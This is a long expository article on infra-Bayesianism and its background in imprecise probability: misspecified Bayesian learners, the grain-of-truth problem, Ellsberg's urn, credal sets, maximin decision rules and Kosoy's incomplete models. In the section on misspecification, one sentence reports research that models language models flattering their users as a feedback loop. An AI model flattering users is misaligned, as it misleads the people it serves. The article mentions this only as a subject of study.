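# Infra-Bayesianism: reasoning and deciding with sets of probability distributions

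## The problem: a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all false

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent should form beliefs, learn and make decisions when it cannot fully describe the world it acts in. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), published its first version in 2020. The theory changes one part of Bayesian decision theory, the standard account of rational belief and choice. A Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some aspects of the world unspecified. This change is meant to address a weakness in the standard account that appears when all of the agent's hypotheses are false.

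### Agents, environments and priors

The standard account divides time into rounds. In each round the agent takes an action and then receives an observation. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, and a policy is a rule for what the agent does after every possible history. The environment, which produces the observations, is a function μ that gives the probability μ(o | h, a) of each observation o after history h and action a.

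A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history. If the agent pulls a certain lever with probability 0.5, and the lever yields nothing with probability 0.1, then the history "pulled that lever, got nothing" has probability 0.05. The probability of a longer history is likewise the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. A utility function assigns a score to each history, usually by adding up the rewards from each round, and the agent looks for a policy with high expected utility.

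The agent does not know μ. A Bayesian agent therefore starts with a class of candidate environments, its hypotheses, and a prior, which gives them weights that add up to one. After each observation, the agent applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescaling the weights to add up to one again. The new weights are the posterior. Suppose one hypothesis gives a lever a 0.9 chance of paying out, another gives it 0.3, and both start at weight 0.5. A single payout moves the weights to 0.75 and 0.25. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest expected utility when the agent averages over its hypotheses with these weights.

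Most theorems about Bayesian agents assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. If that hypothesis also has positive prior weight w, however small, the prior contains a "grain of truth". The agent's forecast is a weighted average over its hypotheses, so it gives every history at least w times its true probability. This limits the agent's total error, which is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The divergence is the average of ln(P/Q) under the true distribution P, where Q is the forecast, and it is zero only if the two agree. Summed over any number of rounds, the expected divergence is at most ln(1/w). For a true hypothesis with a prior weight of one in a million, the limit is about 13.8. Because the limit stays the same however many rounds there are, the forecasts must become accurate in the long run.

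The guarantee covers only what the agent will observe under its own policy, so the agent may stay wrong forever about the results of actions it never takes.

### When no hypothesis is true

If the true environment has prior weight zero, the inequality gives no guarantee, and the agent is "misspecified". Its posterior may still converge. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, for repeated independent observations, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) illustrate this with an agent that considers two possibilities, A and B, when the truth is a third, C. If the chance of some signal is 0.5 under A, 0.9 under B and 2/3 under C, the divergences of A and B from the truth are about 0.057 and 0.201, so the agent becomes certain of A, which is false.

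Whether this does harm depends on the decision, because Berk's theorem doesn't take utility into account and the hypothesis with the best statistical fit may be a poor guide to action. There may also be no best fit to settle on. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) considers an agent that assumes that coin tosses are independent and that the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, with all biases equally likely at the start. After h heads in N tosses, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(N + 2). If heads and tails alternate, the estimate tends to 1/2, which matches the frequencies but misses the pattern. If the tosses come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), the estimate never settles. After the first seven tosses, five of them heads, the agent puts the chance of a head at 6/9, and the next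 eight tosses are all tails. At the end of every later run, it again gives a probability near 2/3 to the outcome that won't occur in the next run, and each time it takes about twice as long to recover.

*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) gives conditions under which the posterior converges even though every hypothesis is false and the data depend on one another in complex ways. Such results require some regularity in the source of the data. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy granted that guarantees exist for ergodic environments, roughly those that settle into a stable statistical pattern, but considered ergodicity too strong an assumption for realistic cases.

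An agent that acts also influences its own evidence. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) shows that such an agent's posterior concentrates on the models that fit best given how often it has taken each action. New beliefs lead to new actions, which can change which model fits best. In some of the paper's examples, even the action frequencies never settle. The agent can also settle on a mistaken conclusion, as in a case the paper cites from earlier work, about a teacher who does not understand regression to the mean. Whatever the teacher says, pupils who have just done unusually badly tend to do better next time, and those who have done unusually well tend to do worse. Criticism therefore seems to work and praise seems to backfire, and further teaching supplies more of the same evidence. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues,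 2026) uses this loop to model language models that flatter their users.

### A guessing game

A small game shows the harm misspecification can do. A source produces an endless sequence of bits, one per round. Before each bit appears, the agent either guesses it or abstains. A correct guess earns 1 point, a wrong guess earns 0, and abstaining always earns 0.6. The agent sees the bit in either case. Every even-numbered bit is 0. Nothing is known about the odd-numbered bits, and they need not follow any rule.

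Suppose an agent assumes that it is seeing independent tosses of one biased coin, where θ is the unknown chance of a 1. Under this assumption, a guess of 0 is worth 1 − θ and a guess of 1 is worth θ, so the agent guesses 0 when its estimate of θ is below 0.4, guesses 1 when it is above 0.6, and abstains in between.

- If the odd bits are fair tosses, a quarter of all bits are 1. The estimate tends to 0.25 and the agent comes to guess 0 in every round. It is right in all the even rounds and half of the odd ones, an average of 0.75.
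- If the odd bits are all 1, half of all bits are 1 and the estimate tends to 0.5. Neither guess looks better than 0.5, so the agent abstains and gets 0.6 per round, although the sequence simply alternates and a perfect score was available.

An agent that knew only the rule for the even bits could guess 0 in even rounds and abstain in odd ones, averaging 0.8 whatever the odd bits were. This is also the infra-Bayesian solution. The coin agent can do better if the odd bits are mostly 0 too, since its constant guess of 0 then earns up to 1 per round. But it is not guaranteed 0.8, and because it ignores the order of the bits, it cannot learn the rule that would give it that guarantee, however much data it sees.

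Enlarging the hypothesis class is an obvious fix, but it can still fail. If the agent models the even and odd rounds with separate coins, it averages 0.8 when the odd bits are fair and 1 when they are all 1. Now suppose the odd bits are chosen by an opponent who foresees the agent's move, answering every guess with the opposite bit and every abstention with a 0. The zeros push the agent's estimate for the odd coin below 0.4, so it guesses 0 and receives a 1, which raises the estimate again. The estimate stays around 0.4, which requires a 1 in 40 per cent of the odd rounds. The agent guesses wrong in those rounds and abstains in the other 60 per cent, so it averages 0.36 in the odd rounds and 0.68 overall. It detects no problem, because the frequencies match a coin with a bias of 0.4. Another hypothesis would fix the agent's play against this opponent, but there are good reasons to doubt that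 an agent could ever have enough hypotheses to include the truth.

### Why the truth lies outside the class

One reason is that an agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so each must take less computation than the agent as a whole, and much of the real world is hard to compute. Every hypothesis therefore describes a world of low computational complexity. The agent gives probability one to the world being like that, and no evidence can lower a probability of one. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy called this a "dogmatic belief" of Bayesian agents.

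A commenter on Gelb's post objected that learning does not always require simulation. The example was an unknown function that assigns a number to every graph (a set of points, some of them joined by lines). The number is either the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another, or the size of the largest group in which no two are joined. As far as anyone knows, neither number can feasibly be computed for large graphs. Yet a learner who may choose the graph can identify the function by asking for its value on one graph in which every point is joined to every other, because the first function gives the number of points and the second gives 1. The reply accepted the example but called such cases contrived. It argued that nobody is likely to find a class of hypotheses that people can write down, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description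 of the universe. This is a judgement about plausibility and not a theorem, but it is hard to dispute for any agent that acts in the physical world.

The problem is harder because the agent is part of the world. It runs on hardware that other things can damage or alter, and it may alter itself. A complete hypothesis about the world would have to contain a complete model of the agent, including all its hypotheses. Kosoy also mentions an older paradox, that nobody can tell you for certain what you will do, because you might listen to the prediction and do the opposite. Researchers call these the problems of embedded agency.

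Other agents pose a problem even if one ignores both points. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who know the rules of their game but not each other's strategy. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. But the strategy that does well against everything in H may lie outside H, and if both players use it, both assumptions are false.

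The grain-of-truth problem is to find a reasonably large class without this defect. It goes back to work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer in 1993. They showed that if the players of an infinitely repeated game each give positive weight to the others' actual strategies and play Bayes-optimally, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example of how easily the condition fails. Two players repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The class of hypotheses contains, for every round t, the policy "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect for ever", along with the policy that never defects first.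 For any prior over this class, a Bayesian player's best response is also in the class. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, the policy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the Bayes-optimal policy is no longer in it. Two Bayesian players have trouble meeting the condition because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and they cannot each be more powerful than the other.

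Leike and colleagues found a way round this with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", even about programs that consult the oracle themselves. A program might ask what it is likely to output and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, in this case with equal chances, so that both outputs are equally likely and the answer is consistent. Such an oracle makes it possible to define a class that contains every computable policy and also the Bayes-optimal responses to them. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, corrected and extended the result in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They concede that the 2016 version had not fully solved the problem as Kalai and Lehrer posed it.

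Wyeth and colleagues regard the problem as solved, but a year later Kosoy and Pathak still call it open. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because much depends on what the class is for. The strategies in the new class are only limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of answers that converges on the right one but can never determine how close its current answer is. This solves the problem as game theory, but it does not give an agent with a fixed amount of computation a class that contains both its rivals and itself.

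### Dutch-booking Bayesians

A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look acceptable but together are certain to lose money. Gelb uses the idea to show what can happen to a Bayesian who meets a better predictor. There are two yes-or-no questions, A and B, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Omega, a powerful agent who can foresee both the true answers and its opponent Bob's replies, decides which question to ask. Bob may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and an incorrect one loses $1.

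Bob is a Bayesian with a joint probability distribution over the true answers and Omega's choice of question. He makes the ordinary causal assumption that his reply does not influence the facts. Under any such distribution, once he hears the question, either yes or no has probability at least 1/2, so he values a bet on that reply at 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05 or more. He therefore always bets. But his planned replies to A and B are both correct with probability only 1/4, and otherwise Omega asks a question that he will get wrong. His true expectation is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of 47.5 cents per round, whereas he would lose nothing by declining.

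Bob wins a quarter of the time, so he isn't sure to lose a single round, but over many rounds a loss is practically certain. Experience won't teach him to decline, because every hypothesis that respects his causal assumption recommends a bet, and so does every weighted average of them, including any posterior. He could avoid the losses with a hypothesis in which the right answer depends on the reply he gives, which Gelb calls an odd causal structure. A defender of Bayesianism may well answer, fairly, that Bob's class of hypotheses was too narrow and should include Omega. But an exact model of Omega includes Omega's model of Bob, which brings back the problem of the last few pages.

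### Traps, and the usual remedy

Even with a grain of truth in its prior, an agent can fall into a trap, an irreversible mistake after which it can never again do as well as it could have done. For example, in one environment, a first step to the left brings a reward of 1 in every later round and a first step to the right brings 0 forever, while in another the directions are reversed. No policy does well in both, because the agent can't learn which environment it is in until after it has taken the irreversible step. Leike and colleagues point out that a Bayes-optimal agent also avoids actions that it believes may be traps, so it may never find out that they were safe, and the bias of its prior persists even though the prior contains the truth. Theorems about learning therefore usually assume that there are no traps.

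The usual response to the failure of realizability is agnostic learning. The learner assumes nothing about the environment, but fixes a class of strategies and aims to do nearly as well as the best of them. The amount by which it falls short of that strategy is its regret. In the guessing game, the class might consist of "always guess 0", "always abstain" and "guess 0 in even rounds and abstain in odd ones". Because the agent sees every bit, it can work out after each round what all three would have earned and shift towards whichever has earned the most so far. The method works well here and needs no hypothesis about the odd bits.

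Kosoy and Pathak survey results showing that, in other settings, learning is harder when every hypothesis may be false. In supervised learning, where the learner predicts labels from examples, some natural problems are computationally easy if the class contains a perfect rule but intractable if the learner must merely match the best imperfect one. In online learning, where predictions and outcomes alternate, agnostic regret is generally much larger than realizable regret. In bandit problems, where the learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of its pick, regret grows with the square root of the number of strategies in the class. A million strategies multiply it by about a thousand, and for infinite classes there are impossibility results.

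Reinforcement learning, where actions also change the situations the agent meets later, is usually worse still. Suppose a lock opens only after one sequence of 20 left or right turns. If the class contains all 1,048,576 sequences, the learner has to do as well as the one that works. Failed attempts reveal almost nothing about the other sequences, so it can do little except try them in turn. More computing power would not help, because the learner lacks data.

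Kosoy and Pathak instead keep the assumption that one hypothesis in the class is true, but allow each hypothesis to specify the environment only partially. The learner then has to perform as well as the best strategy available to someone who knows the true hypothesis but nothing about what it leaves unspecified.

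## Sets of probabilities before infra-Bayesianism, 1921 to 1991

A hypothesis that leaves part of the world unspecified needs a weaker form of belief than a probability distribution. By 2020, economists, statisticians and philosophers had studied such forms for about a century. Infra-Bayesianism builds on their mathematics, and some of their disputes apply to it too.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds or can measure them, from uncertainty, where they can't. Economists now speak of Knightian uncertainty when an agent has no grounds for assigning probabilities. *Decision under Uncertainty* (Hill, 2018) begins with two urns that John Maynard Keynes described in 1921. One holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and the other holds them in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing white seems to be 1/2 for both, since nothing about the unknown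 urn favours either colour. But Keynes held that the argument for 1/2 has more "weight" for the urn with known contents.

A Bayesian can represent part of the difference. The agent from the previous section considers all biases of a coin equally likely at the start. Before any tosses it gives heads a chance of 1/2, and a single head would raise this to 2/3. After 100 tosses with 50 heads it again gives heads a chance of 1/2, but one more head would raise this only to about 0.505. The agent values a single bet on heads at 1/2 in both cases, so the weight of its evidence doesn't affect whether it takes the bet. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which the weight of evidence does affect how many people bet.

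### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or green in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and a winning bet pays 1. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many would also rather bet on "blue or green" than on "red or green". In both choices they take the bet whose odds they know.

No single distribution fits this pattern. Let r, b and g be the probabilities of the three colours. Someone who maximises expected value and prefers red to blue must have r > b. Preferring "blue or green" to "red or green" requires b + g > r + g, which means b > r.

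Now suppose the agent keeps every distribution that agrees with what it knows about the urn, so r is 1/3, b is anything from 0 to 2/3, and g is the rest. It judges each bet by its lowest expected value over all these distributions. The bet on red is worth 1/3 whatever the urn contains, but the bet on blue is worth 0, because there may be no blue balls. The bet on "blue or green" is worth 2/3, and the bet on "red or green" is worth only 1/3, because there may be no green balls. This agent therefore makes both of the common choices.

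Ellsberg's pattern is robust in many experiments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), but some studies find it rarer than usually supposed. Hill notes that if there are ten possible colours instead of two, people tend to prefer the unknown urn, which a worst-case reasoner would never do. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain the pattern with ordinary probabilities, by suggesting that people suspect whoever offers a bet can rig it. Someone who filled the urn after hearing the bet would leave out the blue balls if the bet was on blue, and the green ones if it was on "red or green". All this is evidence against worst-case reasoning as a description of people, but weaker evidence against it as a theory of how an agent should choose, especially an agent that may really face such opponents.

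### Credal sets and lower expectations

The philosopher Isaac Levi called a set of distributions that stands for one state of belief a credal set. In the usual definition the set is nonempty, closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex (it includes every weighted average of its members). If f is a quantity that depends on an uncertain outcome x, its expected value under a distribution p is E_p(f) = Σ p(x) f(x). The lower expectation of f over a credal set C is

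L(f) = min { E_p(f) : p ∈ C }.

The upper expectation of f is the maximum expected value of f over C, which equals −L(−f). Under the maximin rule, an agent chooses the option whose utility has the highest lower expectation. If C has a single member, this is ordinary expected utility maximization. If C contains every distribution, the agent compares options only by their worst possible outcomes.

Lower expectations don't add the way ordinary expectations do. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on blue and a bet on green are worth 0 each, but the two together are worth 2/3. In general, L(f + g) is at least L(f) + L(g), because the distribution that is worst for f may not be worst for g.

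Requiring a set of distributions to be convex doesn't change a maximin agent's decisions, because adding all the averages of the set's members leaves every lower expectation the same. The expected value of f under the average λp + (1 − λ)q is λE_p(f) + (1 − λ)E_q(f), which can't be lower than the smaller of E_p(f) and E_q(f). If we picture an opponent who picks the distribution to hurt the agent, the opponent gains nothing by choosing at random. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) sets out how to recover a closed convex set from its lower expectations L(f), by taking all the distributions p for which E_p(f) ≥ L(f) for every f. Such a set therefore holds no information beyond its lower expectations, which are all a maximin agent uses.

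For other purposes, convexity has a drawback. Suppose two advisers agree that events X and Y are independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Averaging their distributions with equal weight gives each event a probability of 1/2 and both together 5/18, where independence would require 1/4. A convex set that contains both advisers' distributions therefore also contains some in which X and Y are not independent, although both advisers agree that they are.

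### The theorem of Gilboa and Schmeidler

A rule that reproduces Ellsberg's choices might have strange consequences elsewhere. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) proved a theorem, published in 1989, that identifies exactly which preferences the maximin rule produces. These are preferences over acts. An act assigns each state of the world a lottery with known odds. An equal mixture of two acts f and g gives, in each state, an even chance of getting what f yields there or what g yields there.

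Four of their six axioms are standard in decision theory:

- Weak order: the agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- Continuity: if f is better than g and g better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture is worse.
- Monotonicity: an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
- Non-degeneracy: the agent is not indifferent between all acts.

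The fifth axiom, certainty-independence, weakens the standard independence axiom, which requires that an agent that prefers f to g also prefers a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h, whatever h is. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h is constant, meaning the same in every state. Ellsberg's urn shows why the restriction matters. An agent that values bets on blue and on green at 0 each is indifferent between them. If each is mixed equally with a bet on green, the bet on green is still worth 0, but the bet on blue becomes an act that pays 1/2 on average if the ball is blue or green, which is worth 1/3. The added bet has hedged the bet on blue. A constant act can't hedge, because mixing it with f and g scales their lower expectations by the same factor and adds the same amount to both, which doesn't change their order.

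The remaining axiom is uncertainty aversion. If the agent is indifferent between f and g, it must consider a hedge that mixes the two at least as good as either.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if, for some utility function u and some closed convex set C of probability distributions, the agent ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over C. C is unique, and u is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

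The proof builds the set C from the preferences. Constant acts involve only known odds, so the classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern supplies a utility function for them. Every other act is as good as some constant act, whose utility becomes the act's value. Certainty-independence ensures that raising the utility in every state by a fixed amount raises the value by that amount, and uncertainty aversion ensures that the value of a sum is at least the sum of the values. Let I(b) denote the value of a pattern of payoffs b. For each b with positive value, an argument about separating convex sets yields a distribution under which the expected value of b is I(b) and the expected value of any other pattern a is at least I(a). C consists of these distributions together with their averages and limits.

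Gilboa and Schmeidler also connect the result with statistics. If C contains the possible distributions in a statistical problem, the axioms lead to minimising the worst expected loss, the criterion Abraham Wald had recommended in 1950 for problems without a known prior.

The axioms drop the sure-thing principle, which is that a preference between two acts shouldn't depend on what they pay in states where they pay the same. Bets on red and on blue both pay 0 if the ball is green. Raising that common payment to 1 turns them into bets on "red or green" and "blue or green", and the Ellsberg preference flips. Anyone who finds the principle compelling will reject maximin for this reason alone.

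### Levi, Walley and rules that leave options open

Levi and the statistician Peter Walley kept the sets but did not make maximin the general rule of choice. Levi distinguished a person who has exact probabilities but can't report them from one who has none, and he thought that having none could be perfectly rational. In *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) he required a choice to be "E-admissible", meaning that it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the set.

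Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) interprets the lower expectation L(f) as the agent's buying price for f, meaning that the agent would pay any amount below that price to receive f's payoff. The upper expectation is the agent's selling price. For a ticket that pays 1 if the ball from Ellsberg's urn is blue, the buying price is 0 and the selling price is 2/3, and the agent does not trade at prices in between. A Bayesian has the same buying and selling price, and so always finds at least one side of a bet acceptable.

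Walley could therefore start from prices and derive the set. An agent that will pay 0.6 for a ticket on blue and 0.6 for a ticket on "not blue" would spend 1.2 for a guaranteed payoff of 1, and no credal set fits its prices. An agent makes a milder mistake if it offers 0.3 for a ticket on red and 0.2 for one on blue but only 0.4 for a ticket that covers both colours, since it would already pay 0.5 for the two separately. Walley's "natural extension" corrects this by computing the highest price that the agent is committed to paying for each gamble, given its other prices. This price is the gamble's lower expectation over all distributions that agree with those other prices.

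This reading suggests another way to compare options. The agent prefers d to e if it would pay something to swap e for d, that is, if the lower expectation of the difference d − e is positive. An option is "maximal" if the agent prefers no other option to it. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares the rules on an example where the agent must take one of six options, whose values depend on a coin with a chance of heads between 0.28 and 0.7. Each option's expected value is linear in the chance of heads, so its values at the two ends of the range determine the rest.

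| Option | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Expected value if heads has chance 0.28 | Expected value if heads has chance 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

Under maximin the agent takes option 5, whose expected value never falls below 2.35. Levi's rule excludes option 5 because it allows only E-admissible options, and those are options 1, 2 and 3. Option 2 has the highest expected value if the chance of heads is below 0.4, option 3 if it is between 0.4 and 2/3, and option 1 if it is above 2/3. Options 1, 2, 3 and 5 are all maximal. Option 4 is not maximal because option 5 has a higher expected value throughout the range, and option 6 is not maximal because option 1 does.

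The maximin choice, option 5, is not best under any distribution, but this oddity disappears if the agent may randomise. Taking option 3 with probability 0.8 and option 2 with probability 0.2 gives an expected 2.4 on heads and 2.4 on tails, which is better than option 5. This mixture is also E-admissible, since options 2 and 3 are tied for best when the chance of heads is 0.4. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximin choice is E-admissible whenever there are finitely many options, the agent can mix them freely and its set of distributions is closed and convex. Replacing a set that isn't convex with its convex hull can change which options are E-admissible, but not which one maximin picks. If the chance of heads were known to be either exactly 0.28 or exactly 0.7, the maximin choice among the six would still be option 5, but option 3 would no longer be E-admissible.

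### Elga's argument that rational credences are sharp

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational agent has an exact probability for everything. He grants that this is hard to believe in some cases. If a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, no exact probability seems right for toothpaste coming next. But Elga rejects imprecise beliefs because he thinks there is no acceptable account of how they should guide action.

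Someone offers an agent two bets on a proposition H, one right after the other, and announces both in advance. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both yields a sure $5, so an agent that cares only about money shouldn't refuse both, whatever it believes about H. A Bayesian agent of this kind never has to refuse both, because at least one bet has positive expected value whatever probability p it gives H. Bet A's expected value in dollars is 15 − 25p, which is positive when p is below 0.6, and bet B's is 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 0.4.

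If the agent's probabilities for H instead run from 0.1 to 0.8, Levi's and Walley's rules permit it to refuse each bet, and so to refuse both. One way to prevent this is to make the agent bet as though its probability were the midpoint, 0.45. But it would be strange for evidence too vague to fix a probability of exactly 0.45 to fix a price of exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. Another way is to treat refusing bet A as a commitment to take bet B. Elga compares an agent that has refused bet A with one that was never offered it. They have the same beliefs about H, the same possible gains and losses from bet B and no other concerns, so he sees no reason why rationality should require only one of them to take bet B.

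The argument does not work against maximin, although Elga at first thought it did. A maximin agent would refuse either bet on its own, because the worst expected value is −$5 for bet A and −$7.50 for bet B. But this agent knows that both bets are coming. If it takes bet A, it will also take bet B, because the two together guarantee $5. If it refuses bet A, it will also refuse bet B and end with nothing. It therefore takes both. Sahlin and Weirich defend the rule against Elga in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Chandler (2014) also answers him in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*. Elga (2012) accepts the correction in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, but adds that a maximin agent will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information, which is a problem with how it updates its beliefs.

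Defenders of the permissive rules need a different reply. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, consider Elga's assumptions too strong and hold that a rule may legitimately permit refusing both bets. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, avoids the argument by treating imprecise belief as a kind of vagueness. The maximin reply is stronger because it doesn't require excusing an agent who passes up a certain $5, though it does require the agent to look ahead. The same reply is available to any theory that ranks whole policies by their lower expectations, since "take both" is then the best policy.

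### Where the edge of the set comes from

Maximin is still open to Elga's complaint about false precision. An agent whose probabilities for H run from 0.1 to 0.8 will pay at most $10 for the $100 ticket, and that limit depends on the lower bound being exactly 0.1. If evidence can't single out one probability, it is hard to see how it could single out two. Replacing the set with a set of sets doesn't help, because the new set has exact boundaries too. The philosopher Jon Williamson calls this regress the "uncertainty escalator" and recommends using a single probability instead.

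The agent also can't just include every distribution that its information allows. If it did, a bet on black from an urn of unknown composition would be worth 0 to it. Hill points out that the agent would then rather bet on black from an urn with one black ball and 99 white ones, which seems absurdly cautious. A set that includes every prior also stays that wide whatever the agent observes. Letting the chance of black range only from 0.4 to 0.6 avoids the absurdity, but the narrower range may reflect either further beliefs or a greater tolerance for uncertainty, and the mathematics doesn't distinguish the two. Of two maximin agents with the same utility function, one is more averse to uncertainty exactly when its set contains the other's. A Bayesian represents beliefs with probabilities and values with utilities, and Hill regards the loss of this division as a serious departure.

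The usual defence of stopping at sets is pragmatic. A credal set is a model of belief, and a model should be only as complicated as its purpose requires. A credal set can produce Ellsberg's choices, unlike a single distribution or a distribution over distributions that the agent averages into one. Under maximin, going further to sets of sets changes nothing, since the worst case over several sets is the worst case over all their members pooled together.

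That removes the regress but not the arbitrariness, which matters more in some cases than in others. In Ellsberg's urn, the limits 0 and 2/3 follow from the number of balls. Nothing similar fixes the limits for the stranger's bag, so a defender of sets of probabilities has to admit that setting them is partly a matter of choice.

### Foundational work in 2026

Researchers in imprecise probability, as the field is now called, have not settled on one formalism. *Imprecise probability foundations* (Quaeghebeur, 2026), lectures for a July school in Munich, lists credal sets, lower expectations, sets of desirable gambles, choice functions and several other representations. An early example in the lectures concerns a cheap blood test that doesn't distinguish group A from group B. Of eight people, five have A or B, one has AB and two have O. One treatment has an effectiveness of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and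 0.1 for groups A, B, AB and O, and the other has 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. The average effectiveness of either treatment lies between 0.425 and 0.4875, depending on how many of the five have A and how many have B. Maximin ranks the two treatments equally, but giving each person a treatment chosen at random guarantees an expected average of about 0.456, which is the kind of hedge that Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom describes.

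There is also no agreed way to update a set of probabilities, and *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) denies that any single operation deserves to be called the update of an imprecise model. The choice of decision rule also remains open, and it has practical effects. In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), the value of doing more research before a decision depends on which rule the decision-maker follows. Measuring the accuracy of imprecise beliefs is harder still. Ordinary forecasts can be scored so that forecasters expect their best score only if they report what they really believe. The statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no scoring rule that gives a single number can do this for imprecise forecasts.

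Despite these gaps, machine learning researchers use credal sets. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) draws on work that applies them to deep learning and learning theory. Infra-Bayesianism uses them in a modified form. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) lists Levi and Walley among its foundations and identifies the difference as an extra number, the offset, which accompanies each probabilistic component and which ordinary credal sets lack.

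## The 2020 proposal: hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism grew out of Kosoy's earlier work on forecasting. In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) considers an observer who watches an endless sequence of observations and keeps forecasting the rest. The source of the sequence may be too complex for the observer to model, but the sequence may still have some simple features that a good forecast should capture. In her example, the sequence consists of pairs of bits, and the second bit of each pair repeats the first. Even if the first bits follow no rule, the forecasts should eventually assign a probability near 1 to the second bit matching the first.

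### Incomplete models

An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. An ordinary hypothesis is a set with a single member. The model for the paired bits contains every distribution under which the two bits of each pair are certain to match. A model can also limit probabilities without fixing any observation, for example by requiring each of three possible observations to have a probability of at least 0.1 every time. This fits any process seen through a sensor that reports a uniformly random observation 30 per cent of the time. One source can satisfy many incomplete models at once.

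Kosoy's main theorem is that for any list of incomplete models, finite or infinite, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability one, to every model on the list that the true source satisfies. This holds even if the source is an adversary that sees the forecasts before it produces the next observation. Kosoy calls this setting "partially realizable", because the source must satisfy a model on the list but is otherwise free.

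The proof uses an imaginary market, an idea adapted from earlier work on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Gamblers with limited budgets bet against the forecaster at prices equal to its forecasts. The forecaster sets the prices so that the gamblers as a group can't make a net profit, which also limits how much any one of them can win. In the example, before the second bit of each pair, one gambler buys a ticket that pays 1 if the bits match. If the bits always match, this gambler never loses, and gains 0.2 on each ticket bought at a price of 0.8. Because the gambler's total winnings are limited, the price must approach 1.

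Convexity makes the same argument work for other models. If a forecast lies outside a closed convex set, some quantity has a higher expected value under every member of the set than under the forecast. A gambler can buy that quantity at the forecast's price and expect a profit if the model is true.

The theorem doesn't tell an agent how to act, because it includes no actions or utilities. Each forecast is also a single distribution, so the forecaster for the paired bits has to give some probability to the first bit of each pair, where it has no model to rely on. An agent that acted on those probabilities could lose every bet to an opponent who knew the forecast. To avoid this, it would have to keep track of which parts of the forecast its models support.

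### From forecasting to acting

In 2020, Appel set out to summarise Kosoy's posts about incomplete models in one short piece. The mathematics did not work, and Kosoy then found a more general theory that included her earlier ideas as special cases. After five months, they published it in August as a sequence of posts under their online names, Diffractor and Vanessa. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* credits Kosoy with almost all the ideas and theorems, and Appel with writing the posts and filling out the proofs.

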